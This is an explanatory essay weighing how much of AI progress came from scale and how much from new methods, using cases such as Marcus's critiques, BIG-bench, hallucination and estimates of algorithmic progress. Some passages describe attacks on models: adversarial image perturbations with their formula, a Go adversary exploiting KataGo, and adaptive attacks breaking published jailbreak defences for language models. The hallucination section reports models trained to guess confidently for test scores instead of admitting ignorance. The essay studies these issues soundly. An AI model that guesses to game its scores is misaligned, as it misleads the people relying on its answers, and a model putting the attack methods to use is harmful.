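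Models can learn from little data if one doesn't count their training. GPT-6 Astra learned most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer moves than the human baseline. But a child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many.

AI systems now have two of the eight abilities and have four others in part. There has probably been less progress on the other 32 limitations, because developers can train for abilities that can be tested. Items such as "concept formation" have no pass mark, so people can argue indefinitely about whether a system has achieved them.

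Cremer and Whittlestone also mapped which abilities might make others possible, though they stressed that the map was preliminary. In an earlier workshop paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, they had picked two abilities as early warning signs of rapid progress. One was symbol-like representation, which lets a system use a placeholder such as *x* to stand for different things. They expected grammar and mathematics to depend on it. The other was flexible memory, which they expected to help with analogies and continual learning.

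Neural networks have since learned grammar and mathematics without anyone adding a separate mechanism for symbols. Either they learned symbolic representations from data, or these abilities don't need them. Networks have also improved much more at analogies than at continual learning, although both were supposed to depend on flexible memory. A list of missing abilities can wrongly suggest, as it did here, that each one needs its own invention.

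### Marcus's ten limitations

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, suggested that the field might be approaching a wall and listed ten limitations. The right-hand column gives their state in 2026:

| Limitation in 2018 | In 2026 |
|---|---|
| Needs a great deal of data | Partly true |
| Transfers poorly to changed situations | Partly true |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Mostly overcome |
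| Struggles with open-ended inference | Mostly overcome |
| Is not transparent | Mostly true |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Mostly overcome |
| Cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Disputed |
| Presumes a largely stable world | Mostly true |
| Gives answers that people can't fully trust | True |
| Is hard to engineer with | Too vague |

Nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far", so most of them were observations about the systems of 2018. He made his prediction in the text, where he argued that human-level flexibility would need entirely different tools alongside deep learning.

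Marcus invented the word "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, to show how little data people need to learn an abstraction. People who hear the definition immediately know whether they have a schmister, but he thought deep learning had no way to learn an abstraction from a definition. Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* repeats his related doubt about whether networks could easily acquire ideas like "sibling". By 2020, GPT-3 could use an invented word sensibly after reading one definition. The need for data had moved to pretraining, which now requires more data than ever.

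The objection about hierarchical structure came with a precise test called SCAN, a small language of commands such as "jump around left twice" created by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni. According to the blog post *Deep learning - deeper flaws?*, the best recurrent network got 99.9% right on commands like those in its training set but only 20.8% on longer ones. Networks that had seen "jump" only on its own could hardly ever follow "turn right and jump". In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI language model 14 worked examples and had it break each long command into shorter ones. It got at least 99% right, including on longer commands. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting had scored 16%, so the result depended on the prompting method as well as the model.

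Marcus traced most of the ten problems to networks failing on examples unlike those they trained on. In 1997 he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. They could copy some new even numbers but turned 15 into 14. An even number always ends in 0 in binary, so the output unit for the last digit had learned only to give 0, and it couldn't use what the other units had learned about copying. Adding hidden units and layers made no difference.

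A modern language model can copy odd numbers, but its training text is full of them. Marcus's diagnosis can therefore be right even though models have overcome so many of his examples, because pretraining on much of the web left far fewer ordinary questions outside the range of the training data. Marcus had asked how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and wrote that "no training set will tell us that," but models trained on a large enough set could answer the question.

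On this view, models should still be fragile when a question takes an unusual form, and there is some evidence that they are. Marcus cited a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang in which adding distracting sentences to a passage lowered the average accuracy of 16 question-answering systems from 75% to 36%. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found a similar weakness on much harder problems. Adding a remark about how much cats sleep to a mathematics problem could more than double a reasoning model's chance of getting it wrong.

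The objection about causation goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three levels of question:

1. Association: what tends to occur together?
2. Intervention: what will happen if I do this?
3. Counterfactuals: what would have happened if I had acted differently?

Pearl argued that data from one level can't answer questions at the next without a causal model, and that deep learning works only at the first. The argument is strong for a system that only observes, but language models are also trained on what people learned from experiments, and reinforcement learning lets a model act and observe the results. Astra pressed the controls in ARC-AGI-3 and worked out what they did. It is less clear whether such models have a general understanding of causes or many separate pieces of causal knowledge.

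Marcus also considered unsupervised learning as a remedy, and thought it useful but not enough to solve his ten problems. Such a system learns without human labels, for example by predicting the next frame of a video. Pretraining, which applies the same idea to text, later accounted for most of the progress on three of the ten.

A bolder claim from the same period has failed more clearly. *The limitations of deep learning*, an essay on the website of Chollet's neural-network library Keras, claims that even millions of product descriptions paired with their source code would not be enough to train a model to turn a description into a program. Coding agents now routinely write small programs from descriptions, though they are less reliable on large ones.

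### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In March 2022 Marcus published his best-known criticism, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in Nautilus (2022). It makes three arguments against relying on scale:

- Scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension.
- They are observations that might stop holding, not laws of nature.
- On models larger than GPT-3, scaling was already starting to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

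The first two are sound warnings. Of the four items in the third, reasoning was a poor choice, because Minerva scored above 50% on the MATH benchmark only three months later. Common sense has improved greatly too, and leading models now correctly answer the grape juice question that he and Davis had put to GPT-3 and that he used again here. Truthfulness has held up best.

Exactly two years later, Marcus graded his own article in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He marked nearly every point "still true" or "pending", and said he would only update the examples and slightly soften the title.

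Some of those grades are fair. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Marcus replied that deep learning hadn't replaced a single radiologist. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, according to *The New York Times*. But employment also depends on law, liability and demand, so staffing is weak evidence about how well a program reads scans.

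His grade for driverless cars favored his own position too much. He wrote in March 2024 that there was still no commercial rollout, but Waymo had been charging passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco since August 2023. Waymo's cars use detailed maps and several kinds of sensors, so they don't show that scale alone was enough.

Other points can't be graded. Marcus said machines were a long way from "genuinely" understanding language, and in 2024 he conceded that some people saw a superficial understanding. No test result would force him to change that judgment. His preferred alternative, combining neural networks with explicit symbols, is also hard to score. The 2022 article cites a NetHack competition in which a program of hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one. Learned programs have since improved, but they haven't solved the game.

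In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed to a bet with terms that are much easier to judge than the article's claims. They listed ten tasks for AI to do by the end of 2027, including mastering the basics of a new video game within hours and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

### BIG-bench

In 2022 about 450 researchers, who mostly built and studied language models, published BIG-bench, a larger list of 204 tasks they believed were beyond the models of the time. The tasks ranged from finding checkmate in chess to guessing a film from a row of emoji. Larger models did better, but every model did poorly compared with people.

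Later that year Mirac Suzgun and colleagues picked out 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater, a set known as BIG-Bench Hard. They first tested OpenAI's Codex by asking for answers directly, then gave it examples with written reasoning:

| | Average accuracy | Tasks above the average human |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, direct answers | 56.6% | 5 of 23 |
| Codex, chain of thought | 73.9% | 17 of 23 |
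| Average human rater | 67.7% | |

Both rows use the same model. Within months of the list's publication, better prompting had overcome much of its hardest part, though only because the model was large enough to benefit.

By February 2025 the best models had near-perfect scores on many of the 23 tasks, so Google DeepMind replaced all 23 with harder ones that tested similar skills. On the new tasks, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. These are harmonic means, which give most weight to the lowest scores. For example, scores of 90% and 10% on two tasks have an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%.

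The decline was impressively fast, but some of that speed may be due to contamination. OpenAI found that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data, so it left the benchmark out of its results. BIG-bench also covers only tasks that fit into a short text and have an answer a program can mark, so its 204 tasks provide little evidence about barriers in robotics, long projects or learning on the job.

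The lists establish that many barriers fall quickly and some survive. Those that survive are evidence against scale only if someone has made the relevant systems much larger and measured whether the failure shrank.

### Images altered to fool a classifier

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a tiny change to a photograph, invisible to people, could make a neural network misclassify it. These altered images are called adversarial examples. Marcus listed later cases, including a 3D-printed turtle that a network classified as a rifle.

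An attacker can find such a change with the calculation that trains the network. Backpropagation normally shows how to adjust the parameters to reduce the error. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and calculates how to adjust each pixel to increase it. The simplest attack is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

where x is the image, L is the loss and ε is the largest change allowed to any one value. A common limit is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to full brightness.

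Small changes work because their effects can add up across many values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose a unit gives each a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Random changes of 3% mostly cancel out and typically alter the unit's total by about 0.2. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the total rises by about 9.

Early defences tried to remove fine detail from the image. Buckner's *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* recounts that this worked against some attacks, but that researchers soon found more resilient ones, such as adding a patch of apparently meaningless pattern. The most dependable defence is adversarial training, in which a program alters every training image to fool the network, and the network learns from the altered version. Each training step then takes several times as much computation.

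Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory fitted scaling laws to this method in 2024, varying the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of additional synthetic images. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, on which networks get nearly 100% right when the pictures are unaltered. Their best network got 74% right under attack, about three points above the previous record. The fitted curves rose slowly and levelled off at about 90%, so more compute would bring small gains but not a perfect score.

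But that ceiling is partly due to the test itself. The team showed people the altered images that had fooled its best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off at around 90%, because some of the changes had made the picture unrecognisable or turned it into something else. The real gap is therefore between 74% and roughly 90%.

This is one of the fairest tests of whether scale can fix a remaining failure. However, it covers only one method on small images, and a large model trained on a wide variety of objects might scale differently.

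Results are mixed for language models, where attacks are pieces of text designed to make a model break its rules. OpenAI researchers reported in January 2025 that letting reasoning models think for longer often pushed the success rate of such attacks towards zero, with important exceptions. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to them, and broke most over 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Increasing the defender's compute helps, but testing against a fixed set of attacks makes it look more effective than it is.

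### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against KataGo, whose network they kept fixed, and received a reward for winning. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won over 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but human amateurs could beat the adversary.

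A person could exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the adversary's strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

More search reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When KataGo considered ten million positions before each move, far more than it needs to beat professionals, the adversary still won 72% of the games.

A follow-up in 2024 tested three defences and then trained new adversaries against each:

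| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeatedly training KataGo against new adversaries | 81% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer | 78% |

Researchers have tested reasonably well whether more search removes the weakness, and it was not enough, but they have not tested more training as thoroughly. KataGo's network is tiny compared with a language model, and nobody has trained a Go program with a thousand times more compute to see whether the weakness disappears. There is little reason to pay for that, since existing programs already beat every human who plays normally.

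A program that learns by playing against itself can become superhuman on average and still have weaknesses that its usual opponents never exploit. This may also explain why OpenAI Five lost ten games to a single team.

### Confidently invented facts

Language models often state false things fluently and confidently, a failure known as hallucination. In September 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and two colleagues, three of the four at OpenAI, published an analysis of why this happens, with one part about pretraining and another about tests.

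Some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell from regularities in text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the analysis predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Adding parameters doesn't change this bound. More text can help if it repeats the rare facts, but it also adds new people whose birthdays appear only once.

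The errors could be harmless if models admitted ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday is right one time in 365, which is better than never, so a developer who trains for high scores also trains the model to guess. The researchers suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If t is 75%, a mistake costs three points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

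p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 75%.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, illustrate both effects:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 62% | almost none |
| GPT-4.5, a much larger model | 63% | 37% | almost none |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

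GPT-4.5 made fewer mistakes because it could answer more questions correctly, but it was no more likely to decline the ones it couldn't. The two small models got similarly few questions right, and the newer one made a third as many mistakes because it usually declined to answer.

In November 2025 the company Artificial Analysis tested models on 6,000 harder questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 53%, but on 88% of the rest, or about 41% of the total, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Larger models generally got more questions right, but size hardly predicted whether they would decline when they couldn't answer correctly. SimpleQA and this test both use deliberately obscure questions and don't allow web searches, so these error rates are far higher than those in everyday use.

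Scaling has therefore been fairly tested on this problem. Larger models know more, but scaling does little to change how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. Changing the rewards has worked much better, and it requires neither a larger model nor a new architecture.

### Learning after training

People get better at a job over months, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so nothing from one conversation carries over to the next unless software saves it.

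Training a network further on new material alone can make it quickly lose old skills. Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. It happens because the network uses the same parameters for everything it has learned, and backpropagation changes them to reduce the error only on the new material. Developers avoid it by mixing old data with the new or by training a new model, but both are too expensive to do after every conversation.

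Experimental results conflict on whether larger networks forget less. In 2022, Vinay Ramasesh, Aitor Lewkowycz and Ethan Dyer found that large pretrained networks were much more resistant to forgetting than networks trained from scratch, and that resistance improved with the size of both the network and its pretraining data. In 2023, Yun Luo and colleagues trained language models on a series of new tasks and found that forgetting got worse between one billion and seven billion parameters, perhaps because the larger models performed better to begin with.

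Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of small image-recognition tasks in a row. Its accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a network without hidden layers. Restarting a small number of little-used units at each step largely prevented the decline. This changes the training algorithm, and a larger network trained the original way might only have delayed the problem.

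Developers have mostly worked around the barrier. A model can search past conversations, read a very long prompt or keep notes in files, as Astra did when it recorded the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game. These methods may be enough for many jobs. But notes can hold only what the model can put into words, and people learn many skills that they couldn't write down.

Continual learning has not been fairly tested at scale. The public experiments used small models and short sequences of tasks, and nobody has published a test in which a leading model updates its parameters every day for a year. Companies also have reason not to try, because each customer's copy would drift from the version they tested for safety.

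### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The evidence on forgetting is mixed, but most of these failures shrink with scale or stay about the same. In 2022 a group of researchers offered the Inverse Scaling Prize for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Ian McKenzie and colleagues reported the next year that eleven tasks had won a prize, although none was convincing enough for the top two levels.

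One winning task was to complete a famous saying with a different last word from the usual one. Larger models had memorized the saying better and were more likely to give the usual word. Another task, called hindsight neglect, was to judge whether a bet had been a good decision. Someone who accepts a 90% chance of losing $900 and a 10% chance of winning $5 has made a bad decision even if they win, because the bet loses about $810 on average. But in the prompt's examples, every good bet had won and every bad one had lost. Larger models were more likely to adopt the false rule that winning means the decision was right.

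The prize organisers had tested models of up to 280 billion parameters. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then ran the eleven tasks on PaLM, which has 540 billion and used about five times as much training compute:

| Trend with the larger models included | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Still getting worse | 4 |
| Worse at first, then better | 6 |
| Getting better throughout | 1 |

Showing the model a solved example or letting it write out its reasoning improved the results further. GPT-4 later got every hindsight-neglect question right.

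Wei's group suggested an explanation for the reversals. Each of these tasks contains an easier, wrong task, such as reciting the saying or checking who won. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the easy one, so they score below chance. The largest models can do the real task and ignore the other. If that is right, a rise or fall in scores between two model sizes is weak evidence of what will happen at the next size.

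Compute increased only five-fold, which is a weak test of whether performance on the four remaining tasks would recover. But the problem has since appeared when models use more compute at test time. In 2025 Aryo Gema and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, told models that they had an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability about the variety of apple, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude models got questions like this wrong more often when they reasoned for longer, because they kept trying to use the probability.

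## How much was scale and how much was new ideas

This table compares the six fallen barriers. Each delay runs from the published claim to the result that most clearly overcame it.

| Claimed barrier | Years until it fell | Growth in scale | Other changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks will fail at realistic sizes (Papert, 1988) | 24 | At least 60,000 times more computing power for the same money | Better units, dropout, altered copies of training images | Scale with adjustments |
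| Good translation needs an impossible encyclopedia (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | 65 | Not comparable, since the programs of 1960 did not learn | Learning from text, neural networks, attention | New method that scales |
| A game as long as Dota 2 needs hierarchical learning (reported by OpenAI, 2018) | Under 1 | 8 times more training compute after August 2018 | Shaped rewards, larger network, better settings | Scale with adjustments |
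| Winograd schemas need explicit common-sense knowledge (Levesque and colleagues, 2012) | 8 | 1,400 times more parameters from the smallest GPT-3 to the largest | Pretraining on ordinary text | New method that scales |
| Larger models alone will not solve MATH (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) | 1 | 360 times more parameters than the largest GPT-2 | Technical text, written steps, voting | Scale with adjustments up to 50%, then a new method |
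| No existing technique can approach ARC (Chollet, 2019) | 5 | Undisclosed | Reinforcement learning on written reasoning | New method that scales |

None of the six barriers fell to scale alone, although handwritten digits came close. But the remedy was hardly ever the one the sceptics had recommended. Levesque and his co-authors expected people to write down common-sense knowledge, Chollet recommended searching for programs built from hand-made parts, and many reinforcement-learning researchers were waiting for hierarchy. In all six cases the successful system learned most of what it needed from data or practice, and improved when its developers gave it more.

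The cases differ most in how much was missing when the claim was made. The Dota 2 and MATH barriers fell within about a year because most of the method needed already existed. Translation took decades because both the method and the computers were missing. Deep networks are harder to classify, since backpropagation and convolution were available by 1989 but affordable hardware and large labelled datasets were not.

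### Measuring algorithmic progress

Case studies can show which changes mattered, but not how much. Researchers measure this with effective compute, which counts a better method as if it were more compute. A method that needs half the compute for the same performance has an efficiency gain of 2.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and added the passage of time. In simplified form, without the floor, it reads

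L = A/(N · gᵗ)^α + B/(D · hᵗ)^β

where t is the number of years since a reference date. Each year's new methods act as if they had multiplied the parameters by g and the training data by h, so effective compute grows by g × h a year even if nobody buys more hardware. For example, if g were 1.5 and h were 2, efficiency would triple every year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3. The uncertainty range is 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. A recalculation on updated data, cited in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, widened that range to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

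The main difficulty is that bigger models and better methods arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the estimate. And the formula counts better data as an improvement in methods.

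Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate scale from methods more cleanly. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models, then compared Meta's Llama models within each of three generations. Models in the same generation differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in score should reflect compute alone. On average, ten times the compute raised the score by about 0.39. From one year to the next, the best models' scores rose by 0.30 more than their compute explained. Achieving that extra gain through compute would take 10^(0.30/0.39), or about six, times as much compute each year.

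The central estimate is therefore 6, but the plausible range is 1 to 50. The result depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to estimate the value of compute. Llama 2 implies an efficiency gain of 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 implies 20, and each of these figures is based on only four models.

The Epoch AI essay gives a personal guess that efficiency improves by a factor of 10 a year, with a range of 2 to 50, including gains from training after the pretraining stage. It adds that this guess could easily change. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research with no additional hardware. He found that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than knowing everything else in the model.

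Estimates of algorithmic progress are higher still for matching a level that some model has already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a median of 16× per year from one analysis and gives a final guess of 20×, with a range of 2× to 200×.

Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. But that figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed to learn from. A catch-up rate measures how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls, and it is weak evidence of how much new methods help the best models improve.

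### Dividing the credit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the training compute of the largest models has grown about 5 times a year, and puts the gain in efficiency at 2 to 6 times. If efficiency triples, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. Because the factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms:

compute's share = ln 5 / ln 15 = 1.61 / 2.71 = 59%

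| Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share of the growth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 10 | 41% |

Credible estimates of compute's share of AI progress range from two fifths to over two thirds. Whether a writer calls that progress "mostly scale" or "mostly ideas" usually depends on which estimate they picked.

Studies of model performance, as opposed to growth rates, tend to attribute more to compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) attribute 60–95% of the improvement in predicting text to larger models and datasets. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. It concludes that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The compute of the top models in the data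 grew about 5,000-fold, while methods available to everyone improved only 7.5-fold.

That probably overstates how much compute mattered. Their leading model for the first year is Meta's Llama 2, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which was much stronger and had used far more compute. Starting from GPT-4 would make the growth in compute much smaller. Their estimate for shared methods is more useful here. Over the roughly 1.6 years between the midpoints of the periods they compare, it averages about 3.5 times a year, close to the older estimate.

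### Ideas that pay only at large scale

Dividing the credit between scale and new ideas assumes that a new idea saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose instead that an old architecture's reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.075), where C is compute, and a new one's in proportion to C^(−0.09). To match the new architecture, the old one needs compute in proportion to C^(0.09/0.075) = C^1.2, so the new one's advantage, the ratio of the two amounts of compute, grows as C^0.2. If compute grows 5 times a year, the advantage grows by a factor of 5^0.2, or 38% a year. A statistician would measure this as steady algorithmic progress even if there had been no new ideas since the new architecture. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post by a self-described non-expert, argues that this kind of artefact explains much of the estimated halving, every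 eight months, of the compute needed to reach a given performance.

The exponents in that example are invented, but there is experimental evidence for the effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with a small modern transformer, replaced its improvements with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an LSTM (an older recurrent network) to a transformer, suggested a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the measured reduction was only 7.9-fold because the improvements' effects partly overlapped.

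The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When the team replaced the post-2017 improvements with their older versions, the scaling exponent hardly changed, so those improvements seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

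Extending these lines to the compute levels of 2023, about 10²² operations, gives three contributions:

- The move from LSTMs to transformers: 352 times.
- The corrected balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found: 3.7 times.
- All the other improvements in the study: 2.6 times.

Together, the changes produced a gain of a factor of about 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 per year. The two changes that help more at larger scale account for 88% of that gain, measured logarithmically.

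If this is right, most of the measured progress came from a couple of ideas and the growing budgets that made them valuable. A laboratory limited to 10¹⁶ operations would have gained only about 20-fold from the same improvements. The measured rate also depends on which model is the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the network for each token, becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM. The same series stays exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so its rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

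The extrapolation is very long, though. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the Epoch AI essay objects that the team used LSTM runs of under 10¹⁷ operations to draw conclusions about budgets many thousands of times larger. An earlier version of the study, which extended the lines to 10²³ operations, gave a total of over 20,000. The direction of the finding is more trustworthy than its size, because the advantage grew within the range the team measured.

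It is also unclear what would happen if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme model in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. But it also offers a more hopeful explanation for Gundlach's result. Researchers may have found ideas that suit large compute budgets because they knew their budgets would be large. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for and found different ideas.

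### Where better data belongs

Scale-dependent architectures can't explain all of the progress. According to the Epoch AI essay, models improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, and better data is the likelier reason. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, makes this case for the whole field. Millidge attributes progress from 2022 to 2024 largely to scaling up models and data, with algorithmic changes only recently beginning to contribute more. Millidge argues that even reinforcement learning on reasoning was partly a breakthrough in data, because better training text produced models that succeeded often enough to earn rewards.

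One example is unusually easy to follow. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, trained a model called nanochat to the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, some 600 times less. The forum post on algorithmic progress suggests a possible breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

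The individual factors are guesses, but a large contribution from data is plausible. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational pages.

In small experiments, Patel and Han found that newer data helped more than newer recipes, but they warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They think its main value was in making very large training runs possible. As networks grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes impossibly slow. Researchers had to solve these problems before a larger budget could improve results, and efficiency gains measured on small models reflect almost none of that work. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without much harm.

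### Objections to crediting scale

Within a week of Sutton's essay on the power of general methods, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply called *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that human ingenuity was as important as ever, but that people now used it to design networks and to collect and label examples instead of writing rules for recognising objects. His main example was convolution, a network design that assumes a pattern is the same wherever it appears. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including the human work and the electricity.

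Later work on images supports Sutton about convolution but Brooks about the need for human ingenuity. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied a transformer with almost none of convolution's built-in knowledge to photographs. It did somewhat worse than good convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet's million or so photographs, but as well or better when trained on 300 million. So the built-in knowledge was a substitute for data, as Sutton would expect. But people still had to invent the transformer and assemble the 300 million images, and every case in the table required similar human work.

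David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024) that machine learning sped up because its researchers began routinely sharing data and code and competing on public challenges. Anyone could then download the best existing system, change one thing and find out within days whether it helped. AlexNet fits this account well, since it needed a public dataset for training and a public contest to demonstrate its performance.

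Donoho's account explains why good ideas spread quickly, but scale could still be what made them powerful. His account also implies that progress should slow when researchers stop sharing. The leading companies have published few details of their training methods since about 2023, and their models have kept improving. This is only weak evidence against his account, because the companies still compete on public benchmarks and hire each other's staff.

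In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson of MIT and his colleagues expected that progress through ever more compute would become economically and environmentally unsustainable. Statistical theory suggests that reducing a model's error by a factor of k takes at least k⁴ times the compute. They found that image recognition had needed closer to k⁹ times, so halving the error took about 500 (2⁹) times the compute.

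Matching past performance takes less and less compute, which is the usual reply to this objection. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the compute that major developers needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years. But this answers only half of the objection, because advancing the frontier has kept getting more expensive. Growth of 5 times a year compounds to about ten million times in a decade, which no budget can match for long. Thompson co-authored both the Mertens and the Gundlach studies, and each warns that progress may slow if compute stops growing.

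Sara Hooker, who called scaling laws "broken", points to small models that beat much larger ones. Her paper *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) reports, for example, that the smallest Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion and came out the year before. If performance depended only on size, the larger model would have done better.

Parameter count is a poor measure of scale, however. Meta trained the small Llama on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 4 × 10²⁴. The small Llama therefore had 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon but used only about 5 times less compute. Meta's larger Llama 3 models, trained in much the same way, beat the small one. Hooker is right that better methods let small models overtake old large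 ones, and that parameter counts make bad policy thresholds. Her examples don't show that a small model can beat a large one of the same generation, which would have to be true for scale to be unnecessary at the frontier.

### Are more new ideas needed?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, did as much as anyone to popularise scaling. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and added, "So it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers." He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, mainly because models generalise much worse than people. Transformer illustrates the gap with driving. A learner in Florida must log 50 supervised hours before getting a licence, while Waymo's system has driven over 200 million miles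 and still makes strange mistakes.

Yann LeCun thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before he left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs. He favours systems that learn from video and other senses and predict a compressed summary of what will happen next, rather than every word or pixel. At Meta, a robot using this approach moved objects it had never seen. The result is promising, but the tasks were short and simple, and so far nothing built this way rivals language models at mathematics or programming.

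Sutton's objection is about goals. In September 2025 he told Patel that language models imitate people and are "not about figuring out what to do". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would then be one more example of researchers relying too much on human knowledge. This criticism fits pretraining better than it fits the newest models, which learn from rewards for right answers. But even these models normally stop learning after release.

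Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that he would bet "there is another new architecture to find" that would improve on transformers as much as they had improved on LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as a retreat from Altman's statement fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The headline overstates the quote. Altman said that a better architecture probably exists, and he could believe that while still thinking the current one is enough for AGI. If the new architecture brought gains like the transformer's, whoever had the most compute would benefit most.

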